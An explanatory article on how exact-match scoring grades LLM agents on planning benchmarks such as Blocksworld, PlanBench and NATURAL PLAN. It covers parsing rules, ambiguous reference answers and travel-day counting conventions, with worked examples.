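# Exact-match scoring of LLM agents on planning tasks with a single reference answer

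## What is a planning task, and what does an exact-match score count?

Planning means working out in advance a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers use exact-match scoring to mark the plans that AI agents produce, and so to measure how well large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) can plan. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, stores one answer for each question. A program compares the agent's answer with the stored one and gives 1 point if every compared detail agrees and 0 otherwise. The agent's accuracy is the share of questions that score 1, and it is usually the figure shown in a results table.

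In *Position*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) trace planning in artificial intelligence to the 1960s, when researchers developed search methods and a formal planning language around a robot project called Shakey. The vocabulary from that period is still in use and helps explain what an exact-match score measures.

### States, actions and goals

In a planning task, an agent gets a description of a small world and must find a way to change it. A *state* is the set of facts true in that world at one moment. Each *action* has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. The *goal* is a set of facts that must hold at the end. Some tasks add *constraints*, such as a budget or a deadline, that rule out plans that would otherwise work.

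Katz and colleagues define classical planning, the simplest version of a planning task, with six items: a finite set of states S, a starting state s₀, a set of goal states S_G, a set of actions A, a transition function f, and a cost for each action. Carrying out action a in state s leads to the state s′ = f(a, s). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a state in S_G, where each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out.

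Blocksworld is the standard small example. It has some blocks, a table and one hand, which can hold a single block at a time. A block is "clear" if no other block sits on it and the hand is not holding it. There are four actions, and *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives their full rules in PDDL, the formal language in which most planning researchers write their tasks. In plain words they are:

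| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y and clear; y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x; y is clear |

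Take three blocks, A, B and C. At the start C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table and the hand is empty. The goal is to have A on B. The hand cannot pick up A straight away, because A is not clear. A plan has to move C first:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | The hand holds C; A and B are on the table and clear |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks are on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
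| 3 | Pick up A | The hand holds A; B and C are on the table and clear |
| 4 | Stack A on B | A is on B; B and C are on the table; the hand is empty |

No shorter plan exists, because the hand has to take C off A, let go of C, take A and place it on B, and each of those moves is one action. There is also no other four-action plan, because the only other useful place to leave C would be on top of B, which has to stay clear for A.

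### Deterministic tasks and agents that vary

Blocksworld is deterministic, meaning each action has one fixed, known outcome. Stacking A on B always leaves A on B, because the hand never drops a block. *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling*, by Smith, Frank and Jónsson, lists this certainty among the main simplifications of classical planning, along with full knowledge of the starting state. Real robots and spacecraft act without this certainty. It helps benchmark designers because a plan that works once works every time, so they can determine definitively whether a plan works.

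The agent can still produce different plans for the same question. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so the same question should in theory yield the same plan.

In practice it often does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to the servers that run the models. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order affects the result. For example, a computer that starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts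 first. A tiny difference like this can change which token ranks highest, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

An agent's score can change noticeably from one run to the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. At temperature 0, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. The agents also executed code, so some of the variation may come from the execution environment rather than the model.

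It also matters which part of the answer varies. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs of agents that call software tools and found that they reliably chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to each one. This variation had no significant relation to success in that setting, but an exact-match comparison that included those details would have marked many of the variants wrong. In Blocksworld, varying the details is more likely to make a plan fail, because they specify which block to move.

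### Identical, valid and optimal

Three properties of a plan are easy to confuse. A plan is *identical* to the reference plan if every compared element matches. It is *valid* if an agent could carry it out and it meets the goal and all constraints. It is *optimal* if no valid plan has a lower total action cost. When all actions have the same cost, an optimal plan is a shortest one. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) defines optimality this way for Blocksworld.

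Suppose the benchmark stores the four-action plan above as its reference, and an agent returns this instead: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. Every precondition holds and A ends up on B, so the plan is valid. It is two actions longer than necessary, so it is not optimal, and it plainly differs from the reference. Here is how it compares with some other answers:

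| Agent's plan | Valid? | Optimal? | Identical? | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four-action plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The six-action plan, which first puts B on C | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Unstack C from A, put down C | No: A never reaches B | No | No | 0 |
| Pick up A, stack A on B | No: A is not clear at the start | No | No | 0 |

Whether a plan is optimal depends on the goal. If the goal had been a tower with A on B and B on C, the six-action plan would have been the shortest solution, and the four-action plan would have failed.

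A plan can also be optimal without being identical to the reference. For example, suppose A is on B and B is on C, and the goal is that C is clear and the hand is empty. The hand must unstack A, put it down and unstack B. It can then put B on the table or stack it on A. Both plans take four actions, and nothing in the task favours either, but only one of them can be the stored answer. Designers can avoid such ties by choosing problems with only one shortest plan. The Blocksworld part of *QuestBench* (2025) finds start states with a single shortest path to the goal by searching backwards from the goal. If the instructions also require the shortest plan, a plan is optimal only if it is identical to the reference.

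Finding a valid plan can be much easier computationally than finding an optimal one. Katz and colleagues point out that anyone can solve any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building whatever the goal requires. Finding the *shortest* plan is NP-complete, and no fast general method is known for such problems. An agent that has learned the simple method can therefore keep producing valid plans that don't match an optimal reference.

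*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023), a set of planning tests for LLMs, includes a similar case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 answers a four-block problem. The yellow block sits on the orange one and the red block on the blue one, and the goal is orange on red. The stored plan has four actions. GPT-4 used six, as the recipe would, because it also needlessly took the red block off the blue one. The benchmark marked the answer as a success because in this test a program checks whether the plan works. An exact-match scorer would have given it 0.

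PlanBench tests optimal planning separately, with instructions to minimise cost. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems when any valid plan counted and 198 of 600 when only an optimal plan did. The two tests used different prompts, so the small difference does not show how much the score for one set of answers would change between the two standards.

### Sequences of actions and schedules

Many benchmarks with "planning" in their name contain questions that look nothing like Blocksworld. The older literature separates planning from scheduling. *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (2011) distinguishes a plan, which specifies which actions to do and in what order, from a schedule, which assigns exact times to them. Smith and colleagues distinguish planning from scheduling by how much choice of action there is. For example, a spacecraft needs a calibrated camera to photograph an asteroid, and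 it must turn towards a suitable target before it can calibrate the camera, so one decision creates the need for others. Planning research has concentrated on such chains, while scheduling research has dealt with much larger problems in which the actions are mostly settled and the difficulty is ordering them within time and resource limits. Smith and colleagues argue that many practical problems fall between the two.

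Finding a meeting slot is close to pure scheduling. In the NATURAL PLAN benchmark's calendar questions, for example, the agent receives several people's busy hours and must name a time that suits everyone. No action changes the state of the world, and checking the answer means testing it against each constraint.

Researchers disagree about whether such questions count as planning. *PLANET*, a survey of planning benchmarks for LLMs (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), includes trip planning and meeting scheduling as one of its categories. Katz and colleagues are stricter, advising researchers to check whether the order of decisions matters and, if it does not, to consider comparing the agent with programs built for constraint problems such as Sudoku. LLM research has largely adopted the broader usage, so a "task" in this field may set a goal, a list of constraints or both.

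The four-action Blocksworld plan contains four action names and six mentions of blocks, all in a fixed order, and a mistake in any of the ten makes the plan score zero. A meeting slot may consist of only a day, a start time and an end time, so equal accuracy on the two kinds of task would not be evidence of equal skill at both.

### Agent systems, trials and accuracy

Developers rarely test an LLM alone. They surround it with instructions, tools, memory and control code that determines, for example, when to call the model again. Together these form an *agent system*, which may include several models. Engineers call the surrounding software a harness or scaffold, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. In coding experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, for example, the model Devstral-2 solved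 an average of 63.5% of tasks with one harness and 34.9% with another. A score therefore measures the whole agent system, even when a results table names only the model.

One complete attempt by an agent system at one task is a *trial*. Write pᵢ for the plan that the agent system returns on task i, and rᵢ for the reference plan. The exact-match score is what mathematicians call an indicator, a quantity that is 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it does not:

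xᵢ = 1 if pᵢ = rᵢ, and xᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Accuracy over N tasks is the mean of these scores:

accuracy = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N.

If 130 of 200 plans match their references, accuracy is 65%. When evaluators run several trials per task, they also average over the trials.

Planning competitions have long used a measure called coverage, which, like exact match, gives each problem 1 if the planner solves it and 0 if not. Coverage counts a problem as solved when the plan is good enough for the type of planning under test, whereas *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) defines exact match as the plan "being identical to the golden plan". Under exact match against optimal reference plans, an agent system that always returns valid plans with two unnecessary actions would have an accuracy of 0%, the same as one that always begins with an impossible move.

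### Why evaluators use exact match

Exact match is attractive mainly because it is cheap to run and always gives the same score for the same answers. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity, reproducibility and ease of debugging as strengths of simple code-based graders, which include exact string matching. Human graders are slow and expensive. An LLM judge is more flexible, but its verdicts can vary between runs, and evaluators need to calibrate them against human ones. Katz and colleagues go further and call LLM judges unreliable for planning problems. They prefer a program that checks validity, but someone has to write that program for each kind of task, while exact match needs only the stored answer and a way to read the agent's.

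Exact match also helps when a task demands an optimal plan. Proving that no lower-cost plan exists can be extremely hard, but the designers only have to find the best plan once, when they build the benchmark, and comparing each answer with it is then trivial. Storing the optimal cost instead would achieve much the same. PlanBench does this, and its scorer checks that a plan is valid and that its cost equals the optimum.

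Anthropic describes the corresponding weakness as brittleness to valid variations. It recommends writing a reference solution for each task to prove that the task is solvable and that the grader works. Under exact match, the reference solution also defines what counts as correct, so any valid alternative that the designers did not foresee or exclude scores 0.

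## How does a scorer turn an agent's answer into right or wrong?

An agent returns its plan as text, and two texts can describe the same plan in different words. Before a program can compare an answer with the reference plan, it has to reduce each to a short list of the same kinds of facts, such as dates and city names. Much of what an exact-match score measures depends on the rules for extracting these facts.

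NATURAL PLAN is a good benchmark for following the scoring process because Zheng and colleagues, who built it at Google DeepMind, published their prompts, their parsing rule and several answers that models gave. Its tasks are in plain English, and the prompt contains all the information the agent needs, including flight connections and driving times.

### From a generated task to a percentage

The designers' program first generates tasks along with their reference plans. For a trip, it picks 3 to 10 of Europe's 48 most visited cities and a stay of 2 to 7 days in each. It adds fixed appointments, such as meeting a friend in Paris between day 3 and day 5, and a list of direct flights taken from Google Flights. For meeting tasks, it creates fictional friends who are free at certain hours in different parts of San Francisco, and takes driving times from Google Maps. For calendar tasks, it fills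 people's working hours with random half-hour appointments, and the agent must find a free slot of 30 or 60 minutes.

| Task type | Tasks | What the agent must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 1,600 | An order of cities with dates, using only direct flights |
| Meeting planning | 1,000 | A one-day schedule that meets as many friends as possible |
| Calendar scheduling | 1,000 | A day, a start time and an end time that suit everyone |

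In the second step, the agent receives a five-shot prompt, which contains five solved tasks of the same type before the question. The examples show the agent how to solve such tasks and give it a template to copy. Every solved trip includes lines such as "Day 5: Fly from Helsinki to Barcelona", and scoring depends on the agent writing its own flights in the same way.

Next, the scorer extracts the facts with a regular expression (a search pattern for text). The pattern for trips matches the word "Day" and a number, followed later in the line by "from", a word, "to" and another word. It turns the line above into the fields 5, Helsinki and Barcelona. The scorer then compares these fields with those of the reference plan and averages the exact-match scores over all tasks of one type.

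Zheng and colleagues tested five models in 2024 and reported these accuracies:

| Model | Trips | Meetings | Calendars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.3% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4 | 31.1% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 45.2% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.6% | 23.9% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.8% | 39.1% | 48.9% |

These figures are now out of date. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) reached 98.4% on meeting tasks with the two Gemini 1.5 models, although they let the models revise hundreds of candidate plans using feedback from an evaluation program. In *Natural Language Planning via Coding and Inference Scaling*, Amonkar, Le Bras and Zhang (2025) found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved all 100 calendar tasks in a sample. In *Object Aligner*, Drchal (2026) used an automatically optimised prompt with Gemma-4-26B, an open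 model, and got exact matches on about 63% of 200 trip tasks.

### A worked example

One of the printed trip tasks asks for 14 days in three cities: 5 days in Helsinki, 5 in Barcelona and 6 in Florence, where the traveller wants to meet a friend between day 9 and day 14. (The stays add up to 16 because a flight day counts towards both cities.) Direct flights connect Helsinki with Barcelona and Barcelona with Florence, but not Helsinki with Florence. Here are the reference plan and GPT-4o's answer:

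| | Reference plan | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First stay | Helsinki, days 1–5 | Barcelona, days 1–5 |
| First flight | Day 5, Helsinki to Barcelona | Day 5, Barcelona to Helsinki |
| Second stay | Barcelona, days 5–9 | Helsinki, days 5–10 |
| Second flight | Day 9, Barcelona to Florence | Day 10, Helsinki to Florence |
| Third stay | Florence, days 9–14 | Florence, days 10–14 |

The pattern matches only the flight lines. The reference plan reduces to (5, Helsinki, Barcelona) and (9, Barcelona, Florence), and GPT-4o's answer reduces to (5, Barcelona, Helsinki) and (10, Helsinki, Florence). Only two of the six fields agree, the day of the first flight and the final destination, so the score is 0.

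The answer is wrong because no direct flight goes from Helsinki to Florence, but the scorer does not check this and has no access to the list of flights. It would also give 0 to a workable plan with dates that differ from the reference answer.

In another printed example, GPT-4o came much closer to the reference plan, which has flights from Berlin to Munich on day 4 and from Munich to Dubrovnik on day 6. GPT-4o had the same flights but put the second one on day 7, so five of the six fields match. This answer also scores 0, and the plan is again invalid because it ends on day 10 of an eight-day trip.

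The scorer is lenient about other parts of the same answer. GPT-4o's text as printed begins "ere is the trip plan", without its first letter, and the line about Berlin mentions a conference that the reference plan leaves out. Neither affects the score, because the pattern skips both lines. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) describes exact match on these trips as requiring the same phrasing as the reference. Under the published rule, however, phrasing matters only in the flight lines, and only if it stops the pattern from matching or changes what the pattern extracts.

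### Mistakes that can pass

If only flight lines count, a plan can contain errors elsewhere and still score 1. Suppose an agent gives both flights correctly but writes "Day 1-5: Visit Paris for 12 days" above them. NATURAL PLAN describes a scoring method that would count this plan as an exact match.

Ge and Guo (2026), in *Roles with Rails*, give a more detailed account. They used NATURAL PLAN to test a system of cooperating agents, and they wrote out the scoring rules as formulas. Their trip rule, which they say follows NATURAL PLAN's own parser, reads the order of the cities from the flight lines and works out the length of each stay from the flight days. If the traveller leaves city k on day tₖ, and t₀ = 1, the stay lasts

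dₖ = tₖ − tₖ₋₁ + 1 days.

For the last city, t is the end day in the final "visit" line. The reference plan above gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5 days in Helsinki, 9 − 5 + 1 = 5 in Barcelona and 14 − 9 + 1 = 6 in Florence. The scorer then compares the list of cities and stay lengths with the stored list.

Under this version, the sentence about Paris still doesn't lower the score, but a wrong end date in the last line does. If an answer has the traveller in Florence on "Day 9-12", the scorer calculates a stay of 4 days instead of 6 and gives the answer a 0.

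The formula also doesn't check any cities added after the end of the reference plan. It requires the answer to have *at least* as many cities as the reference plan, and it compares only that many. An agent could copy the correct plan, then add a flight from Florence back to Barcelona on day 14 and stay there for another week. The first three cities and stays would still match, so the answer would score 1 even though the trip is too long.

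Such cases are probably rare, because an agent that gets every flight right has usually worked out the stays as well and has little reason to add a city. Stray text is a more practical worry, because the pattern matches any line of the right form, regardless of meaning. "Day 5: Do not fly from Barcelona to Helsinki" would count as a flight from Barcelona to Helsinki. Flights in a draft that the agent wrote and then rejected could also count. Ge and Guo guard against this in their prompts, which tell the last agent in the chain to output only the final plan, without explanations or alternatives.

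### Meeting plans

The NATURAL PLAN paper describes one exact-match rule for all three task types. For meetings, however, the formula in Ge and Guo compares the number of valid meetings in the agent's plan with the number in the reference plan, rather than comparing the two schedules. Their strict evaluator goes through the agent's plan step by step, checking travel times, waiting times and each friend's free hours, and counts the valid meetings before the first error. The plan scores 1 if the two numbers are equal.

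The difference matters in the benchmark's own printed example. The traveller starts at 9:00AM and could meet three friends:

| Friend | Free | Minimum meeting |
|---|---|---|
| John | 7:15AM to 11:00AM | 75 minutes |
| Joseph | 4:15PM to 6:30PM | 105 minutes |
| Andrew | 4:30PM to 6:15PM | 30 minutes |

Joseph and Andrew are in different districts, and no schedule can include both. Meeting Joseph for 105 minutes leaves only 15 minutes of Andrew's time, and meeting Andrew for 30 minutes leaves at most 90 minutes of Joseph's. In the reference plan, the agent meets John and then Joseph. A plan to meet John and then Andrew also has two meetings, the maximum possible. It would score 0 in a comparison of names and times, but 1 under the counting rule.

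The 2024 meeting scores probably come from a rule that counts meetings, but this is not certain because Ge and Guo explicitly attribute only their trip rule to the original parser. Other researchers using the benchmark also checked meeting plans for feasibility with a program. The evaluator in Lee and colleagues, for example, counts the constraints a plan violates and the valid meetings it contains. If the original scorer did count meetings, GPT-4's 47.0% on meetings and 31.1% on trips come from different kinds of test, and the gap between them is weak evidence of which task is harder.

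### Fields, spelling and order

The designer of an exact-match scorer has to make several decisions that rarely appear in results tables, including which fields to compare. For trips, Drchal asked for a list of cities with the number of days in each, instead of lines describing flights. Both formats contain the same information, since the stays determine the flight days, but the list has no sentences that could confuse a parser. For shopping tasks, *DeepPlanning* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan trips and purchases, compares the products in the agent's cart with those in a stored cart.

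A scorer can also convert different spellings of the same thing to a common form, which is called normalisation. Without it, a program that compares characters treats "9:30" and "09:30" as different times, and "Reykjavik" and "Reykjavík" as different cities. Ge and Guo normalise times before they compare calendar answers. Their prompts also specify the format for each type of task, because NATURAL PLAN's solved examples use a 24-hour clock for calendars and a 12-hour clock for meetings. For some statistical questions in a different benchmark on reading tables, they accept any number within 10% of the stored answer.

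Normalisation is harder when the agent invents its own labels, for example by numbering the steps of a plan and referring back to them. Drchal measured the effect of such labels without a language model, so any difference in score came from the matching rule. Drchal took 100 computer-generated networks of people and companies, in which each record had an identifier, and made five copies of each network, changing only the identifiers. This produced 500 flawless answers. A scorer that first matched up corresponding identifiers gave every answer 1.000, while one that compared identifiers literally gave an average of 0.738. Both scorers gave partial credit. An exact-match scorer that compared identifiers literally would have given all 500 answers a score of 0.

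The designer must also decide whether order counts. In a second experiment, Drchal took 300 correctly sorted lists, damaged them in various ways and scored the resulting 4,639 pairs under several rules. One small example shows how they differ. The correct order is 1, 2, 4, 3:

| Answer | Order ignored | Order graded | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 3 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 (two neighbours swapped) | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0 |
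| 3, 4, 2, 1 (reversed) | 1.000 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4 (one item missing) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |

Exact match separated correct lists from damaged ones in every pair, which is a strength when the task has one correct order, but it didn't measure how badly a list was damaged. Scoring that ignored order gave full marks to a completely reversed list. That would be fine for a shopping cart but not for a trip, where order matters.

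The choice of rule can also change which agent system scores higher. Ge and Guo scored the same NATURAL PLAN answers with their exact rule and with a partial one that, for example, gives credit for each day of a trip spent in the right city. Under the exact rule, GPT-4o-mini working alone scored 22.1% and a fixed team of agents built on the same model scored 21.1%. Under the partial rule, the team led 56.0% to 50.3%.

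### Answers that a parser cannot read

Sometimes a parser finds nothing to compare. An agent might write "On day 5, take the Barcelona flight from Helsinki", which a person would understand. NATURAL PLAN's pattern does not match this sentence, because "day" is lowercase and no "to" follows the departure city. The scorer finds no flight, so the plan cannot match the reference and scores 0, the same as a plan with an impossible route.

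Some benchmarks make this strictness part of the task. *TRIP-Bench* (2026), a travel benchmark, requires answers in JSON, a standard text format for labelled data, with the correct field names and a fixed time format. This makes sense if another program will use the plan, since a booking system could not read a badly formatted one. However, a formatting error gives very little information about how well an agent plans.

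Evaluators have found several ways to reduce such errors:

- Amonkar and colleagues asked for JSON and, where the software allowed it, restricted the model's choice of tokens so that it could only produce well-formed JSON.
- Drchal did the same, and also repeated a run up to twice if the model got stuck repeating itself and never finished. Answers that were still incomplete scored 0.
- *DeepPlanning* has a language model, Qwen-Plus-2507, convert travel plans from ordinary prose into a fixed structure, which a program then scores. This tolerates almost any wording, but a mistake by the converting model can change the score.
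- *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) sends answers through a format check before it checks the plan itself, as part of a loop that gives the model further attempts.

The last method raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on NATURAL PLAN's meeting tasks from 32.8% to 51.9%. Its loop also checked for schedule conflicts, so we can't tell from the gain how many of the original failures were formatting errors.

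Zheng and colleagues report a single accuracy for each model and task type, with no separate count of unreadable answers. GPT-4o's 3.7% on trips therefore looks suspicious, since the model was close to the best on the other two task types. The researchers examined ten of its failed trips, and all ten broke a real constraint: seven used flights that did not exist and three got the dates wrong. If half of its failures had been formatting errors, a random sample of ten would contain none of them only about once in a thousand times. If a fifth had been, it would contain none about one time in ten. Formatting is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low score, but it could have contributed.

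The number of solved examples in the prompt also affects the score. On a fifth of the trip tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.7% with one example and 39.9% with 800. With the usual five examples it scored 34.8% on the full set, so most of the improvement seems to come from the first few. Zheng and colleagues present the rise as a sign that the model learns to plan from examples. But a few examples also make the template clearer and show how the benchmark counts days, and either could make an answer match the reference without better planning.

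When Amonkar and colleagues asked for JSON and accepted any plan that met all the constraints, giving five examples worked no better than giving none. They used different models, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that the examples helped Gemini 1.5 Pro partly by showing it how to write an answer that the scorer would accept.

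## Does each task really have only one correct plan?

Exact match is fair only if each task has one correct plan, because any valid plan other than the reference scores 0. Zheng and colleagues write that they added enough constraints to each trip and calendar task in NATURAL PLAN to leave a single solution. They don't claim this for meeting tasks, where two schedules can tie.

Some of the tasks they printed are small enough to check by hand.

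### A meeting with six possible times

The printed calendar task is to find half an hour for Harold and Patrick between 9:00 and 17:00 on Monday. Harold is free all day, so only Patrick's appointments matter:

| Patrick is busy | Free time afterwards | Half-hour slots that start on the hour or half hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:30 | 9:30–10:30 | 9:30 and 10:00 |
| 10:30–12:00 | 12:00–12:30 | 12:00 |
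| 12:30–13:30 | 13:30–14:00 | 13:30 |
| 14:00–14:30 | 14:30–15:00 | 14:30 |
| 15:00–16:30 | 16:30–17:00 | 16:30 |

That makes six slots, and there are more if the meeting can start at other times, such as 9:45. The reference answer is the earliest slot, 9:30 to 10:00, but the prompt asks only for a time that works for everyone, and all six do. An agent that answers with any of the other five, such as 14:30, scores 0 even though its answer is correct. An agent that picks one of the six at random would match the reference about 17% of the time.

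Zheng and colleagues describe two kinds of constraint meant to prevent this: a request for the earliest available time and a request to avoid certain hours. The printed prompt contains neither. We can't tell from one example how many of the 1,000 calendar tasks have the same gap, but it isn't the only one. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which language models translate a task into PDDL and a conventional planning program solves it. Some of their scores puzzled them, so they inspected NATURAL PLAN's stored answers by hand and found an unspecified number of calendar tasks with several valid solutions but only one labelled answer.

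An agent can still match the reference by habitually choosing the earliest free slot, as people tend to do when looking for a gap in a diary. If the solved examples in the prompt also use the earliest slot, the agent has a further reason to choose it. This keeps scores up, but the agent gets credit for following a preference that nobody asked for.

### When a travel day counts twice

La Malfa and colleagues found a different problem with the trip tasks. The reference plans count a travel day towards both cities, so day 5 of the trip from Helsinki to Barcelona and Florence counts as a day in both Helsinki and Barcelona. The researchers call this ambiguous, and unrealistic for long journeys, which can take most of a day. They report that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 counted a travel day only towards the city the traveller was leaving, which lowered the models' measured accuracy.

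A great deal may depend on this. Here are the scores of two newer models working alone, averaged over three runs of 50 tasks:

| Model | Calendars | Meetings | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9% | 85.3% | 5.3% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 93.0% | 84.4% | 98.4% |

The models score almost the same on meeting tasks, which also involve travel and fixed appointments, but are 93 points apart on trip tasks. A difference in planning skill is unlikely to produce such a large gap on one type of task and almost none on the other. A different way of counting days would easily explain the gap, because it would make almost every trip plan differ from the reference answer without affecting meeting plans.

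The results for the PDDL system suggest the same thing. It scored 3.3% on trips with GPT-5.4 and 98.0% with Gemini-3-flash. A planning program did the searching in both cases, so the low score probably comes from how GPT-5.4 described the task to that program. This is an inference, because La Malfa and colleagues name GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 as the models that counted differently, not GPT-5.4, and trips can be hard for other reasons. For example, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 4% of 200 ten-city trips.

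La Malfa and colleagues' scoring adds some uncertainty because they used GPT-5-mini, instead of a parser, to judge whether each plan corresponded to the stored answer. Like exact match, this method relies on a single reference, but its judgments can vary. When GPT-5-mini judged the same results three times, the highest and lowest scores for GPT-5.4 working alone differed by 12 points on meetings and by an average of 6.8 points across seven types of task. They differed by only 2 points on trips, so this variation can't explain a gap of 93 points. The judge also accepted nearly all of Gemini-3-flash's trip plans, so it could evidently recognise a plan with the reference dates.

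### Is the agent planning or guessing a convention?

In defence of the benchmark, an agent can work out the convention from the numbers in the task. The stays in the Helsinki trip add up to 6 + 5 + 5 = 16 days, but the trip lasts only 14. Three cities require two flights, and if each flight day counts twice, the total is 16 − 2 = 14. In general, if the stay in city k lasts dₖ days and there are N cities, the length of the trip is

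T = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) − (N − 1).

If a travel day counts towards only one city, the three stays need 16 days and no plan fits. An agent that counts this way has to shorten a stay or overrun the trip, so its plan contradicts a number stated in the task. That plan is wrong, unlike the rejected answers for Harold and Patrick's meeting, which were correct. The formula also rules out return visits, because a third flight would bring the total to 17 city days instead of 16.

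Language models can make this inference, but not reliably. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* shows two pieces of reasoning by GPT-OSS-20B about a trip to six cities in 18 days. The researchers cut off each piece after 100 tokens and had the model answer from there. In one, the model adds the stays up to 23 days, more than the 18 available, and suggests that some days must overlap. The resulting plan met every constraint. In the other, the model treats day 10, which the traveller spends in both Bucharest and Dublin, as a conflict, and the resulting plan met none.

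The solved examples in NATURAL PLAN's usual prompt also reveal the convention, since they show flights on days that count toward both cities. When Zheng and colleagues asked models to check their own trip plans and correct any errors, accuracy fell for every model. The printed prompt for this step contains the task and the model's plan, but no solved examples. In the Helsinki trip, GPT-4 cut a day from both Helsinki and Florence on the grounds that stays of 5, 5 and 6 days add up to more than 14. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged day 5 as an error because it was both a day in Helsinki and a flight day. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be overconfident when they correct themselves. Another possible cause is that the models no longer had the examples and treated the benchmark's way of counting days as a mistake.

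So the trip score depends on both planning skill and knowing the convention that a travel day counts toward both cities. It is reasonable to expect a planner to notice that the numbers fit only this reading, as a careful travel agent would. But every trip depends on the same insight, so an agent that misses it will fail nearly all 1,600 tasks, however well it orders the cities and checks the flights. A gap between two agents' trip scores can reflect planning skill if both follow the convention, but if only one does, the gap mostly reflects that difference.

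Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by stating the rule. *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that check and revise their own answers, includes two extra sentences in its trip tasks. One explains that the traveller can fly on the last day of a visit and arrive the same day, and the other that both the arrival and departure days count towards a stay. Giving one model the same trips with and without these sentences would show how much stating the rule changes its score.

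### Valid trips that fail exact match

*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* criticizes the trip tasks more strongly. Its researchers rejected exact match because, they write, a trip often has many fully valid itineraries. They report numerous plans that met every constraint but differed from the reference, for example by visiting the cities in another workable order, though they give no count. If they are right, Zheng and colleagues' claim that each trip has one solution is wrong.

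Whether a plan is "fully valid" depends on which constraints the checker enforces. The researchers used a program that calculates the constraint satisfaction rate, which is the fraction of a task's constraints that a plan meets. Their examples of constraints are the number of cities, the total length of the trip and the number of days in each city. These three alone would allow any order of cities, or 6 plans for a trip with three cities and 720 for one with six. The researchers also mention alternative uses of valid flights, so the program probably checked flights too. They do not explain how it treated the dates of events.

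Those dates turn out to matter. The six-city trip that the researchers print has the following requirements:

| City | Days | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | 4 | Workshop between day 1 and day 4 |
| Bucharest | 5 | Show from day 6 to day 10 |
| Dublin | 5 | Conference from day 10 to day 14 |
| Split | 5 | None |
| Prague | 2 | None |
| Budapest | 2 | None |

If the traveller must be in an event's city for all of the event's dates, Tallinn takes up days 1–4, Bucharest days 6–10 and Dublin days 10–14. The short visits to Prague and Budapest have to fit between day 4 and day 6, and Split comes last. No direct flight connects Tallinn with Budapest, so Prague must come before Budapest, which leaves only one plan.

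Now suppose the traveller only has to catch part of an event. They could go from Tallinn to Prague on day 4, to Bucharest on day 5, to Budapest on day 9 and to Dublin on day 10. All these flights exist and every stay has the right length, but the traveller misses the last day of the show. The plan would be fully valid under this looser rule, but exact match would give it 0.

A four-city trip printed by Chen and colleagues has even looser constraints. The traveller spends 5 days in Paris, 6 in Athens, 2 in Stockholm and 6 in Santorini, meets a friend in Paris between day 1 and day 5, and attends a wedding in Athens between day 5 and day 10. A wedding usually takes one day, so someone who arrives in Athens on day 6 has a fair chance of being there for it. The direction of flights matters too, because the task lists a flight from Stockholm to Santorini but none back. A model that checked a plan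 using the missing return flight wrongly marked the plan correct.

Trying every order of cities under different rules gives these numbers of valid plans:

| Rule | Helsinki trip (3 cities) | Paris trip (4 cities) | Tallinn trip (6 cities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present for all of an event's dates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Present for at least one of the dates | 1 | 3 | 2 |
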